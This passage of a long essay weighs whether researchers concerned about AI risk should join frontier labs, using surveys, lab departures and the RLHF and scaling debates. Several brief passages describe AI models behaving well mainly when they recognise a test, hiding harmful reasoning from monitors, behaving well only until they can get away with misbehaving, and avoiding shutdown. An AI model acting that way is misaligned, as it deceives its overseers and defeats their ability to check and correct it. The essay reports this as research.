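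For the graduate, the type of job therefore matters more than the lab's total headcount. An engineer whose work AI will soon take over can do little to delay the lab by leaving, and may not have long to influence it by staying. Someone who decides which experiments to run, or checks whether AI-written research is sound, has more influence for as long as people still do those tasks. A junior job might lead to such a position, but automation could also eliminate those junior jobs.

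### Evidence that would settle replaceability

Labs could answer much of this question from their own records. The most useful evidence would be:

- how long a post stays empty after someone leaves, and how long the successor takes to become equally productive;
- how interviewers rated the person who declined an offer and the person who accepted it instead, before they knew who would accept;
- what applicants, new hires and leavers think about AI risk, recorded by an independent body when they apply, join or leave;
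- whether the successor continued the leaver's projects and ran the safety tests the leaver had planned;
- whether delayed experiments were waiting for researchers or for chips.

Studying resignations alone would be misleading, because people may be more likely to quit teams that were already slowing down or abandoning safety work. Researchers could reduce this problem by studying people who left for reasons unrelated to the team, such as illness or a refused visa, and comparing their teams with similar ones that lost nobody. The interview ratings would be most useful for the graduate's decision, because they would show how much a lab loses when its first choice declines an offer.

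## What AI researchers and lab employees believe, and who leaves

307th argues that warnings about AI keep concerned people out of the field. If so, the people who remain should be less worried than their predecessors, or less worried than similar people elsewhere. Surveys of published researchers show no such decline in concern. But those surveys mostly reach people at universities, and their published comparisons group company researchers together as "industry" or "firms". Outsiders learn about the staff of frontier labs mainly from insiders' accounts and from resignations.

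### Ten years of asking published researchers

AI Impacts, Katja Grace's research group, has run the longest series of surveys, inviting people who have published at leading AI conferences. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) kept nearly all the questions from earlier editions. The questions cover the probability that future advances in AI will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

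| Survey year | Responses | Response rate | Median chance of extinction or disempowerment | Even odds of machines doing every task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | Not asked | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5% | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 10% | 2042 |

AI Impacts collected the latest survey answers in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the results, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake.

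The median estimate doubled from 5% to 10% between 2023 and 2024, but opinion moved less than that suggests. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a small group moving from 5% to 10% could have doubled the median. Across three versions of the question in 2024, 51% of researchers gave a chance of at least 10%, so the median only just reached that figure. The average rose much less, from 16.2% to 18.3%.

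The wording of the question also affects the answers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) describes the 2023 edition, in which some respondents were asked about catastrophe caused by humans' inability to control advanced AI. Their median answer was 10%, compared with 5% for catastrophe from AI in general, although the narrower event should be less likely. A change of a few percentage points between years is therefore weak evidence that researchers have changed their minds.

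The falling response rate is another problem, because a survey answered by only a tenth of researchers could exaggerate concern if worried researchers are more likely to reply. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows an extreme case of self-selection. The audience of an event on AI risk at Harvard answered almost the same question, and their average answer before the event was 50.5%, about three times that of the researchers in 2023. Grace and colleagues checked for bias in 2023 and found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates, but the opinions of those who did not reply are unknown.

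Even allowing for these problems, the series provides no evidence that published researchers are becoming indifferent. 307th's filter could still be operating, because the release of ChatGPT between the 2022 and 2023 editions may have alarmed enough people to hide the loss of other worried researchers. Many researchers are both worried and hopeful. In 2023, 68% thought that machines that could do every task were more likely to lead to good outcomes than bad ones, but nearly half of those optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction.

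*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. A person can favour a slowdown and still work on capabilities, as the Anthropic researcher who wants a moratorium does, so the survey is better evidence of what researchers believe than of what they do.

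### Do only 3% of researchers worry about extinction?

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reported that only 3% of AI researchers prioritise existential risks. People who think the fear of extinction is marginal among AI researchers often cite this much lower figure. In June and July 2024, the team emailed 99,516 people who had written AI papers. The stated response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey, but only 5.3% finished it. The analysis covers 4,260 people, or 4.3% of those invited.

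The 3% comes from an open question that asked respondents for the one thing that worried them most about AI. Of the 3,718 people who wrote an answer, 3.4% named a worry that the team classed as existential risk. No worry was very common. Malicious use was the most common at 10.6%, and 8.8% named misinformation.

The team also had separate categories for alignment and control (4.0%), superintelligent or sentient systems (2.0%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Because an answer could go into up to three categories, some may be counted more than once. Together with existential risk, these categories cover between 4.0% and 10.4% of answers.

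The figure is accurate, but it does not mean that 97% of researchers dismiss the danger. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 10% but worries most about fake news would not be part of the 3%. O'Donovan and colleagues prefer their open question because they think asking for probabilities treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and hides their uncertainty. Their question is less useful for finding out whether researchers believe in the risk, but it may better show which dangers researchers would raise unprompted. That matters if a lab needs somebody to raise a danger that everyone else has overlooked.

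About half of the survey's respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable. They were more likely than those who disagreed to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% versus 1%), but also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. A lab that hires people because they believe in AGI could therefore end up with staff who are more worried about these risks and also more eager to move fast.

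O'Donovan and colleagues also describe a survey of 2,352 AI scientists in which Bao and colleagues classed only 0.2% as indifferent and 40.9% as ambivalent, meaning that they saw both high risks and high benefits. These labels describe views of AI's effects on society in general, so the 0.2% is weak evidence of how many are indifferent to extinction.

### Are researchers in industry less worried?

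The older evidence shows hardly any difference between researchers at companies and universities. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues invited 3,030 researchers to take a survey in autumn 2019, and 524 (17%) completed at least part of it. On a scale from 0 to 4, researchers in industry rated their familiarity with AI safety research at 2.31 on average and academics at 2.22, a gap well within the margin of error. Overall, 68% wanted the field to give safety research more priority, with no reliable difference between the two groups.

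However, Zhang and colleagues defined AI safety broadly enough to include making systems more reliable and easier to understand. Someone who worried only about self-driving cars misreading road signs could have answered the same way as someone who feared extinction. The survey also predates ChatGPT and the labs' rapid growth.

It also asked what respondents would do if their organisation decided to work on certain projects. For lethal autonomous weapons, 31% said they would resign or threaten to, compared with 11% for surveillance tools for intelligence agencies and 2% for military logistics. Respondents were predicting their own behaviour in hypothetical cases, and the questions concerned military and intelligence work rather than AI risk. But the answers suggest that many researchers would at least threaten to leave over some projects, and that their willingness to do so depends heavily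 on the project.

A later survey found that people in industry were slightly more sceptical of catastrophic AI risk than academics were. Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and got 111 responses, about 10%. Participants rated their agreement with the statement that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average was 3.57 in industry, 3.27 among academics and 1.57 among safety researchers. But only 16% of the sample, at most 18 people, worked in industry, so the gap between them and the academics could easily be chance. Most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship programme in which Field did the project.

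Field's respondents were also less divided than these averages suggest. Although 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth agreed with both statements. They may think the danger is smaller than people say but still deserves researchers' attention.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the arguments. Only 21% knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. It is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would share some sub-goals, such as avoiding being switched off, as in Russell's example of the machine that fetches coffee. The paper's abstract mistakenly gives 21% as the share who had heard of the term at all.

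People who knew the idea better were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. The causation may also run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. Field had participants read a short text, in most cases a warning about advanced technology. Their opinions barely changed, which is some evidence against the view that sceptics only need to hear the arguments.

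O'Donovan and colleagues, with a much larger sample, found that researchers in firms were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. They did not report a difference between firms and universities in how often people named existential risk. Together, the surveys are weak evidence that researchers in industry are a little more relaxed about AI's risks. But "industry" includes everyone from a frontier lab's chief scientist to an engineer who improves a shop's product recommendations.

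### Who the surveys miss

The attitudes of researchers at frontier labs matter most in this debate and are the hardest to survey. AI Impacts finds survey participants through their publications, and Portfolio says the latest sample probably contains too few frontier-lab researchers because their companies publish less than they used to. The missing researchers could be more worried than the average author, because they see the newest models first, or less worried, because they chose to build them.

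Few surveys follow the same people over time. Most use a new sample for each edition, so a change in the results could mean that individuals changed their minds or that different people replied. In one partial exception, Zhang and colleagues went back to some people who had answered the 2016 survey, but they also called for future studies to track researchers' attitudes over time.

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies predictions, repeatedly surveys the same panel of experts. In *Introducing LEAP*, the institute originally presented 23% as the chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. The experts had instead predicted what share of the panel would say in 2030 that progress had been rapid, and the institute changed how it reported the result after a critic objected. An expert's answer to such a question could change because they had changed their mind about their colleagues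 rather than about AI.

None of these projects has published a record of what a frontier lab's staff believed when they joined, while they worked there and when they left. 307th's claim that the field will increasingly consist of people who don't care about AI risk is therefore untested at the frontier labs, where it matters most.

### What insiders say

Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* (2022) that he thought only a minority of employees would give reducing existential risk from AI as their main reason for joining. He thought more would mention reducing risks of some kind, or the other principles in the company's charter. He said that people in safety roles were more likely than other employees to have joined because of existential risk, and that some employees had come to care about it after joining. He called these strong impressions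 and said he had no survey data.

His account is about motive, so many of the staff could still have believed that AI was dangerous. It also suggests that even in 2022, before ChatGPT's success, most of OpenAI's staff were not there to prevent a catastrophe. If so, a low share of safety-minded staff today may not be due to a recent decline.

Leo Gao says that people who worry about AI risk refuse to join OpenAI, that some who do join leave under stress, and that the company has roughly doubled in size each year. In his view, people who leave mostly do so because they feel sidelined, and the company seldom fires them. This fits Kovarik's description of how dissenters are sidelined. Gao can see this from inside the company, but he has not published a count, and if many of his friends are worried researchers, he will hear about more of their departures than about other people's.

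Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, recently filmed interviews with 22 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and has released 12 of them. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, puts the chance of human extinction at about half, according to smartmania.cz's Czech report on the series, *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts it at 10% or more, which he calls "ridiculously high" in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. He stays at the company because he thinks his work directly reduces the risk, and says he would leave if he stopped believing that.

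Palisade acknowledges that the group is not representative. It approached people through its own contacts, those with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview, and safety teams were overrepresented. The only interviewee from Anthropic was Jeffrey Ladish, who runs Palisade. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told viewers to be suspicious of her because a lab pays her. The interviews are good evidence that some people at the labs believe AI poses a serious danger, but not of how common that belief is.

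### Departures from the labs

In the best-known early departures, staff concerned about AI risk moved from one lab to another and so stayed in the field. In late 2020 and 2021, at least seven people left OpenAI and founded Anthropic, including Dario Amodei, who had been vice-president of research. Amodei has since said that the group expected larger models to keep getting more capable and thought this made alignment work essential.

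OpenAI lost many of its safety researchers over several months in 2024. Kokotajlo told Fortune in August that the number of people there working on AGI safety had fallen from about 30 to about 16. This estimate comes from a former employee who had become a critic, but it is one of the few figures anyone has given. He did not think the researchers had coordinated their departures, and described them as individually giving up.

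At a company with well over 1,000 employees, fourteen departures would change the share of staff concerned about AI risk by about one percentage point at most, but they would nearly halve the group whose job was to prepare for AGI. A survey of all OpenAI's staff might therefore have missed the change.

The people who left gave different reasons and went to different places. Jan Leike, who led the Superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He moved to Anthropic, while Sutskever founded a new AI company. John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, also moved to Anthropic that summer to focus on alignment, but said that a lack of support for such research at OpenAI was not his reason for leaving. Kokotajlo and Miles Brundage left the labs to work on forecasting and policy.

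In April 2024, OpenAI fired the researchers Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, accusing them of leaking information. Aschenbrenner disputed the accusation and linked his dismissal to a security warning he had sent to the board. These dismissals are consistent with Gao's view that such firings are rare, but even one can make colleagues more cautious about objecting.

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned in February 2026 with a public letter saying that the world was in peril from a series of connected crises, including AI and biological weapons. He also wrote about how hard it is to let values govern actions, and said that he hoped to study poetry. The letter makes him a poor example of someone who left a lab only because he feared AI.

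Jacob Coxon, who resigned in September, fits it better. According to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model acquires most of its abilities. That made him a capabilities researcher, the kind of person Soares had asked to stop. He accused both companies of gambling with people's lives, and NDTV reported that he left before his equity in Anthropic had vested. If so, he lost money by acting on his concern, as Kokotajlo had expected to.

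Coxon also wrote, as he was leaving, that those who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" by the end of the decade, and that senior people express more fear in private than in the press. If he is right, the labs are not full of people who find the danger absurd. But he did not say how many colleagues he meant, and people tend to confide in those who share their worries.

Coxon's resignation prompted other lab employees to speak publicly, some without leaving their jobs. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, who put the chance that AI will cause human extinction within the next decade above 10%. Coxon and Hubinger evidently agree about much of the danger but disagree about whether to stay, so a count of resignations would miss concerned employees like Hubinger.

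### How long people stay

The *State of Tech Talent Report* (2025) by SignalFire, an investment firm that tracks careers through public data, found that about 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there two years after joining, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Engineers were eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as in the other direction. Between Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was about eleven to one in Anthropic's favor. These figures don't show what kinds of people leave each lab.

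The pattern fits the idea that researchers who worry about AI gather at the lab with the strongest reputation for safety. It also fits simpler explanations. Anthropic was growing fast and had more jobs to offer, its shares were becoming more valuable, and engineers may have liked its models or its managers. SignalFire's data can't distinguish between these explanations, and they predate the incidents and resignations of 2026.

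If concern explains part of the movement, the movement's effect on safety depends on whether one cautious lab can do more than several labs that each have a cautious minority. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, one concerned team was enough to lower the chance of disaster. But that team took more precautions, and a lab that employs many worried people may not take more precautions.

### Selection, dilution or changed minds

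The evidence about OpenAI fits both selection and dilution. Gao describes selection, with some worried people refusing to join and others leaving. But if the company doubles in a year, it must hire at least as many people as it employed at the start, far more than the few dozen safety researchers known to have left. Growth has therefore probably changed the make-up of the staff more than resignations have.

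That does not establish dilution as the explanation, because growth lowers the concerned share only if new recruits are less concerned than existing staff. They may be less concerned because most qualified engineers have never thought much about AI risk, in which case the share would have fallen even if nobody had warned anyone against working at a lab. Or worried engineers may have turned the jobs down, which would make the warnings partly responsible. Records of a company's employees can't distinguish these explanations, since both produce the same workforce.

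People at the labs have also changed their minds about AI risk, in both directions. Hilton saw colleagues become more concerned after joining. Coxon worked on capabilities for three years before resigning in protest. 80,000 Hours and Byrnes warn that new employees can also become less concerned. If these shifts roughly cancel out, the share of worried staff could stay the same even as many individuals change their minds.

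A survey could distinguish between these explanations if it included people the labs did not employ. An independent organisation would ask the same questions of a random sample of people qualified for lab jobs, applicants who received offers, and new employees. It would then survey the employees again every year and after they left, if they did. It would need to ask about belief, motive and conduct separately.

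| Pattern in the answers | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|
| People who refuse offers or never apply are more worried than those who join | Concerned people are staying away |
| New staff are as worried as other qualified people but less worried than longer-serving colleagues were when they joined | Growth is diluting concern |
| People who leave were more worried, when last asked, than colleagues in similar jobs who stayed | Concerned people are leaving |
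| The same employees give different answers from year to year | People are changing their minds |

Employees would have to trust that their managers would never see their answers. The survey would also have to be large. If the concerned share of a workforce fell from 20% to 15%, researchers would need about 900 people in each of two separate samples to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the usual standard of statistical significance. Zhang and colleagues had 77 answers from industry to their question about familiarity with AI safety. Following the same employees from year to year would usually require fewer people, but the labs, or many of their staff, would have to cooperate for several years.

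## Whether concerned researchers have changed what gets built

No survey shows what frontier lab staff believe, but people who had publicly said they feared AI did some of the field's most influential work. Tracing what happened to that work tests 307th's hopes and Soares's fears more directly than counting attitudes would. People argue most about RLHF, which began as safety research and was later used to train ChatGPT.

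### How RLHF works

A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. That teaches it to continue a document, which is different from helping someone. If a user types a question, the model may add more questions, as if it were completing an exam paper. Developers who use RLHF usually correct this in four steps:

1. People write good answers to sample requests, and the model trains to imitate them. This step is called supervised fine-tuning.
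2. The model produces several answers to each new request, and people choose the ones they prefer.
3. A second model, the reward model, trains on those choices until it gives higher scores to the kinds of answers people prefer. The gap between two scores stands for a probability. If one answer scores a point more than another, people should prefer it about 73% of the time.
4. The language model produces more answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour, because otherwise it tends to drift towards strange answers that score well but that people would dislike.

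The method is useful because people can often recognise good behaviour that they couldn't demonstrate or define. In 2017, Paul Christiano of OpenAI and colleagues there and at DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip without writing a formula for one. They repeatedly showed a person two short clips and asked which looked better. The robot learned from about 900 such choices, which took less than an hour.

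In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) explained that he developed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) partly so that researchers could work on the problems he expected it to have. People can't reliably judge actions whose consequences they don't understand, and an AI trained with a simple version of RLHF might behave well only until it was powerful enough to get away with behaving badly. He hoped to work on remedies, such as having AI assistants help people judge work that is too difficult for them to judge alone. But before 2017, most researchers he talked to thought that training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they weren't interested in what would go wrong if it worked.

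### RLHF's part in ChatGPT

*What just happened?*, a critical history by a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, traces ChatGPT to two earlier projects. InstructGPT used RLHF to make a model follow instructions. WebGPT let a model browse the internet, and John Schulman, who worked on it, argued that a model would be more honest if it could look things up. This argument attracted several researchers who wanted to work on alignment. A researcher on the team described ChatGPT as "WebGPT minus the Web", because it kept the question-and-answer format and the RLHF but dropped the unreliable browsing.

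In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, Nielsen (2023) calls practical alignment work "extremely accelerationist". He thinks that if ChatGPT had behaved like Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users easily provoked into saying terrible things, newspapers would still mention AI only in passing. He compares alignment techniques to the systems that control when a nuclear bomb explodes, since nobody would build bombs that went off at random.

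Christiano thinks that keeping AI bad at doing what people want, in order to slow it down, is like lobbying against a better tax code so that taxes hurt more and voters oppose them. Nielsen's comparison fits if companies would hold back from building powerful systems they couldn't control, while Christiano's fits if they would build them anyway and customers would merely have worse products in the meantime.

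ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users two months after its launch, but how much RLHF contributed to that success is unclear. Christiano gives more credit to the chat format, the easy access and the public's ignorance of how good language models had already become. He thinks supervised training on good conversations would have had a very similar effect. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that the biggest problem with earlier chatbots was that they said controversial things, and that writing enough good examples to prevent this would have been much harder than using RLHF.

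Both sides cited evidence from other models. OpenAI had released text-davinci-002, which used only supervised training, and then text-davinci-003, which used a reward model. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested the second model was a real but modest improvement. But OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 on the outputs that human reviewers rated highest, so it had already benefited from human feedback. The later model may also have started from different data.

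*What just happened?* cites OpenAI's finding that people preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of a version of GPT-3 more than 100 times its size. It treats the larger model as one that had already undergone supervised fine-tuning, which would make the finding strong evidence against Christiano. But the sentence it quotes from OpenAI mentions only GPT-3. If that means GPT-3 without supervised fine-tuning, the result shows that the four-step process as a whole works well, but not how much the last three steps add to the first.

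In February 2023, Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, became hostile to some of its users. Habryka took this as evidence that a chatbot without RLHF was commercially unviable, relying on the writer Gwern Branwen's guess that Microsoft hadn't used RLHF to train it. One commenter thought Microsoft had instead done the supervised training badly, because Sydney repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF did not. Another mentioned Character.AI, whose chatbots impressed people and seemed to rely mostly on prompts and examples of role-play, though they may have used RLHF too.

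### Would RLHF have come anyway?

Christiano thinks others would certainly have developed RLHF once it became commercially important, and that his team only did it earlier. Habryka replied that GPT-3 had been available for well over a year before ChatGPT, and in that time the only other lab focused on capabilities that had built its own RLHF system was Anthropic, where many of the same people worked.

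Christiano answered that Schulman's team had built ChatGPT, and that Schulman would have come up with RLHF or something equally good. Habryka objected that Schulman also cared about safety and might have dropped the work if someone had argued forcefully that it removed an obstacle to selling AI. Christiano doubted that Schulman would have dropped it, because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

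Their exchange exposes a weakness in the usual argument that if one researcher doesn't do the work, someone else will. *What just happened?* points out that people who worried about AI often justified their work this way, when the person most likely to replace them also worried about AI and was using the same excuse. If all of them had refused, RLHF might have been delayed considerably, even though one researcher's refusal might have delayed it very little.

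Another commenter argued that if RLHF was coming anyway, Christiano's work on it had achieved nothing for safety. Christiano replied that doing things sooner and differently matters, and that this is the main effect of most work in science and engineering. But if his work brought later safety research forward, it also brought forward a more attractive product. If RLHF was inevitable, both the benefit and the harm of his work were smaller, but that doesn't show which was larger.

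Christiano and Habryka each estimated how much sooner AGI would arrive. Christiano made what he called a wild guess that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent from 2017 to 2020, which comes to a few days. Habryka guessed that ChatGPT had attracted about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano accepted that this was possible if total investment was as high as Habryka thought, between $200 billion and $500 billion a year. Habryka's estimate of the time lost was higher because he expected much of the extra money to go directly towards AGI and saw some chance that ChatGPT had greatly intensified the race between companies.

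| Source | What the estimate covers | How much sooner AGI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His own work at OpenAI, 2017–2020 | A few days |
| Christiano, in the comments | The release of ChatGPT | 1 to 4 weeks |
| Habryka, in the comments | The extra investment and racing after ChatGPT | 8 to 16 weeks |

Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which would make RLHF responsible for at least four to eight weeks. These estimates are guesses by two people who were arguing with each other, but even the highest is under four months. Habryka also worried that Google and Microsoft would be less careful than the labs then in the lead, and that their entry into the race would make AI harder to regulate.

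### Conjecture's reply

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), from the AI safety company Conjecture, rejected Christiano's reasoning three weeks after he published it. It argued that obvious ideas can go unused for years when few people work at the frontier and they face little market pressure. Its example was chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user gets better answers by having a model work through a problem in steps. A small group of players of the text adventure game AI Dungeon knew the trick a few years before it became widely known. Labs began training models to work in steps only after it was widely known.

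This is good evidence that discoveries can be delayed, but the example is a technique other than RLHF. Conjecture conceded that RLHF or something similar might have been developed eventually, and didn't estimate how long that would have taken.

Conjecture also used a hypothetical curve to argue that progress compounds, so a small advance now can bring catastrophe much closer. In the comments on *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*, an alignment researcher at DeepMind objected that the "small" advance on the graph was as much as the whole field would achieve in a third to a half of the remaining time. The researcher also said that compounding adds nothing if capabilities grow exponentially.

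Suppose AI's capabilities double every year, and a discovery raises them by 1% today. The field would have made that much progress anyway in about five days, so every later level of capability arrives about five days early, whether it is two years away or twenty. The time saved stays constant even though the absolute gap in capability keeps growing. It is also constant for any other growth whose speed depends only on how capable AI already is, because the discovery moves the field forward along the same curve.

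Conjecture's argument is stronger if a discovery also attracts money and people, because capability then grows faster. If ChatGPT had permanently raised the growth rate in this example by 2%, a level of capability ten years away would arrive about ten weeks early. Investment therefore matters more to the dispute than compounding in general. A Conjecture author replied that an extra $2 billion of investment would grow to far more over ten years at 20% a year, but declined to work out a fuller model because it would not be a good use of the company's time.

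The two sides also disagreed about "overhangs", capabilities that exist but that nobody has yet put to use. Christiano argued that avoiding RLHF would have led people to underestimate AI for longer, and that progress would then have been more abrupt when they realised their mistake. Conjecture answered that using up an overhang is the same as advancing capabilities. *What just happened?* adds that people who worry about AI have used this argument to justify speeding up algorithms, investment and public awareness, each time assuming that something else would slow AI down later. That assumption fails if they speed up everything that could hold AI back.

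Conjecture concluded that people who advance capabilities for the sake of safety need overwhelming evidence that doing so is worthwhile, because they can gain money and prestige by finding excuses. The DeepMind researcher replied that many alignment researchers feel the opposite pressure, since their friends and colleagues disapprove of capabilities work. Both pressures exist, so the evidence on RLHF's benefits and the evidence on its harms deserve equal scrutiny.

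Christiano himself identified a weakness in the case for the benefits. He had expected the more ambitious methods that build on RLHF to start giving interesting results with fairly small language models, but he underestimated the size needed by a factor of about 100. Researchers could therefore have waited for someone else to develop RLHF and spent the time on methods that work with smaller models. RLHF is now a standard tool for safety researchers, but they didn't need it as early as he thought.

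### What would decide the dispute over RLHF

An experiment could measure how much RLHF adds to a product. Researchers would train two versions of one base model on equal budgets, one with RLHF and the other only on well-written examples. They would assign users to the versions at random and record how many came back and how many paid. They would also have people try to provoke each version into embarrassing replies. One commenter warned that ordinary benchmarks could miss the difference that matters most to a large company, which is how a model behaves when users try to abuse it.

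The experiment couldn't show when RLHF would have arrived without Christiano and his colleagues. For that, historians would need internal records from before ChatGPT's release:

- whether OpenAI had a version without RLHF that it considered good enough to release;
- whether teams at Google, Meta or elsewhere had begun similar work without drawing on OpenAI's research;
- whether Google and Microsoft had already planned the investments that people attribute to ChatGPT.

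If a version trained on examples did nearly as well and other teams were months away from RLHF, Christiano's estimate of a few days would look about right. If that version failed badly with users and no other team was close to RLHF, Habryka's estimate could be too low. Neither result would show how much RLHF helped safety, because that depends on what researchers learned from it that they couldn't have learned later.

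### Scaling laws and GPT-3

In the argument with Habryka, Christiano said the strongest case that people like him had done harm was about their role in training language models, not RLHF. The central figure in that work is Dario Amodei, who trained as a physicist and worked at Baidu and Google before joining OpenAI in 2016. That year he was lead author on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which turned general worries about AI into problems researchers could study in experiments.

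According to *What just happened?*, Amodei wrote an unpublished document around 2018 arguing for the "big blob of compute" hypothesis, roughly the view that AI becomes more capable mainly through more computing power. He then pushed OpenAI to build much larger successors to GPT-1, a language model built mainly by Alec Radford and Ilya Sutskever. He led the effort to train GPT-3 on 10,000 specialised chips.

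Safety was one of Amodei's reasons for wanting a stronger model. He told the journalist Karen Hao in 2019 that he wanted one strong enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences". Geoffrey Irving, who led much of the early RLHF work on language models, recalled that his team struggled to make models obey instructions and decided to make the models stronger. *What just happened?* reports that Christiano opposed this strategy inside OpenAI, and that Amodei also wanted to increase the company's lead over China. People who shared a fear of AI risk therefore disagreed about whether to build the stronger model.

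In a January 2020 paper on scaling laws, Amodei and colleagues found that a language model's prediction error falls predictably as developers increase its size, training data and computing power. With enough data, making a model ten times larger reduced the error by about 16%. A company could use such a rule to estimate how much better a larger model would be before paying to train it. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced a few months later, was more than 100 times larger than GPT-2.

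Others supplied many of the ingredients. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design these models depend on, and Christiano points out that Radford's method of training it on large amounts of text had nothing to do with alignment. But few people were willing to bet heavily on scale. *What just happened?* recalls Jan Leike telling DeepMind's safety team in 2019 that AGI might be about six years away, and suggests that almost nobody else at DeepMind apart from Shane Legg found such views plausible. Google had plenty of chips but had chosen not to scale up its language models aggressively.

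This is one person's recollection, and nobody has carefully estimated how long scaling would have taken without Amodei. But it is a better reason than RLHF to think that concerned researchers sped up AI, because here they changed how much a company was willing to spend, which can make progress faster. Safety researchers did gain more realistic systems to study, but that benefit would also justify building a stronger model at any point, because the stronger model would be more realistic still.

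### DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

People also attribute to Michael Nielsen the broader claim that worry about AI risk helped create DeepMind and OpenAI. Good evidence supports it. Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, already thought AI might cause human extinction. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding when AGI was still a fringe subject, and had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI.

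OpenAI also began partly out of fear of DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014. Altman wrote to Elon Musk in 2015 that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, so someone other than Google should do it first.

This shows that concern contributed to both companies, but it doesn't show that AI would have stayed in universities without it. DeepMind's founders also wanted the benefits of AGI, and Google was already hiring leading AI researchers and would have kept investing. Concern probably had more effect on when companies began to aim openly at AGI and how many did.

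Amodei and the others who left OpenAI to found Anthropic argued that some dangers appear only in the most capable models, so safety researchers need access to those models. They also argued that a lab at the frontier can influence regulation and set standards that its competitors feel obliged to match. Both arguments require Anthropic to keep up with the companies whose speed it fears. Anthropic has since weakened its promise to pause if its safeguards were inadequate.

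Anthropic says it had trained an early version of Claude by the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March. So a lab led by concerned people was willing to give up a head start, but this delayed public chatbots by a few months at most, because OpenAI, which also had safety researchers, released one first.

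### Interpretability

A single artificial neuron often responds to many unrelated things, so interpretability researchers look for patterns of activity across many neurons, each pattern corresponding to one idea. In 2024, Anthropic found such a pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its models. When researchers artificially strengthened the pattern, the model brought up the bridge in almost every conversation, which was evidence that the model used the pattern.

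People worried about AI risk established much of the interpretability research at AI labs. Chris Olah, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, pursued it at Google and OpenAI before helping to found Anthropic, and Neel Nanda leads a team that works on it at Google DeepMind. Even Dan Hendrycks, in criticizing the rush into the field, assumes that Anthropic's leaders changed what others studied.

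Companies would probably have done some of this research anyway for commercial reasons, but much of it concerns things customers don't ask about, such as whether a model recognises that it is being tested. In 2025, Anthropic found internal signs of this recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5. When researchers suppressed them, the model behaved somewhat worse in some tests, which suggests that a model can behave well partly because it recognises the test.

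The safety benefit of interpretability is still modest. Nanda's team cut back its work on one popular method in 2025 after simpler techniques did better at detecting harmful requests. The research also has side effects, as the earlier dispute over the Hyena design showed. Still, interpretability appears to have changed the direction of research while affecting its speed less than RLHF did, since nobody has pointed to an interpretability result that helped a product as much as RLHF may have helped ChatGPT.

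### Keeping a model's reasoning readable

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it for signs that a model is cheating or planning something harmful. Many safety researchers ask labs not to penalise such reasoning in training, because a model may learn to hide it while behaving just as badly.

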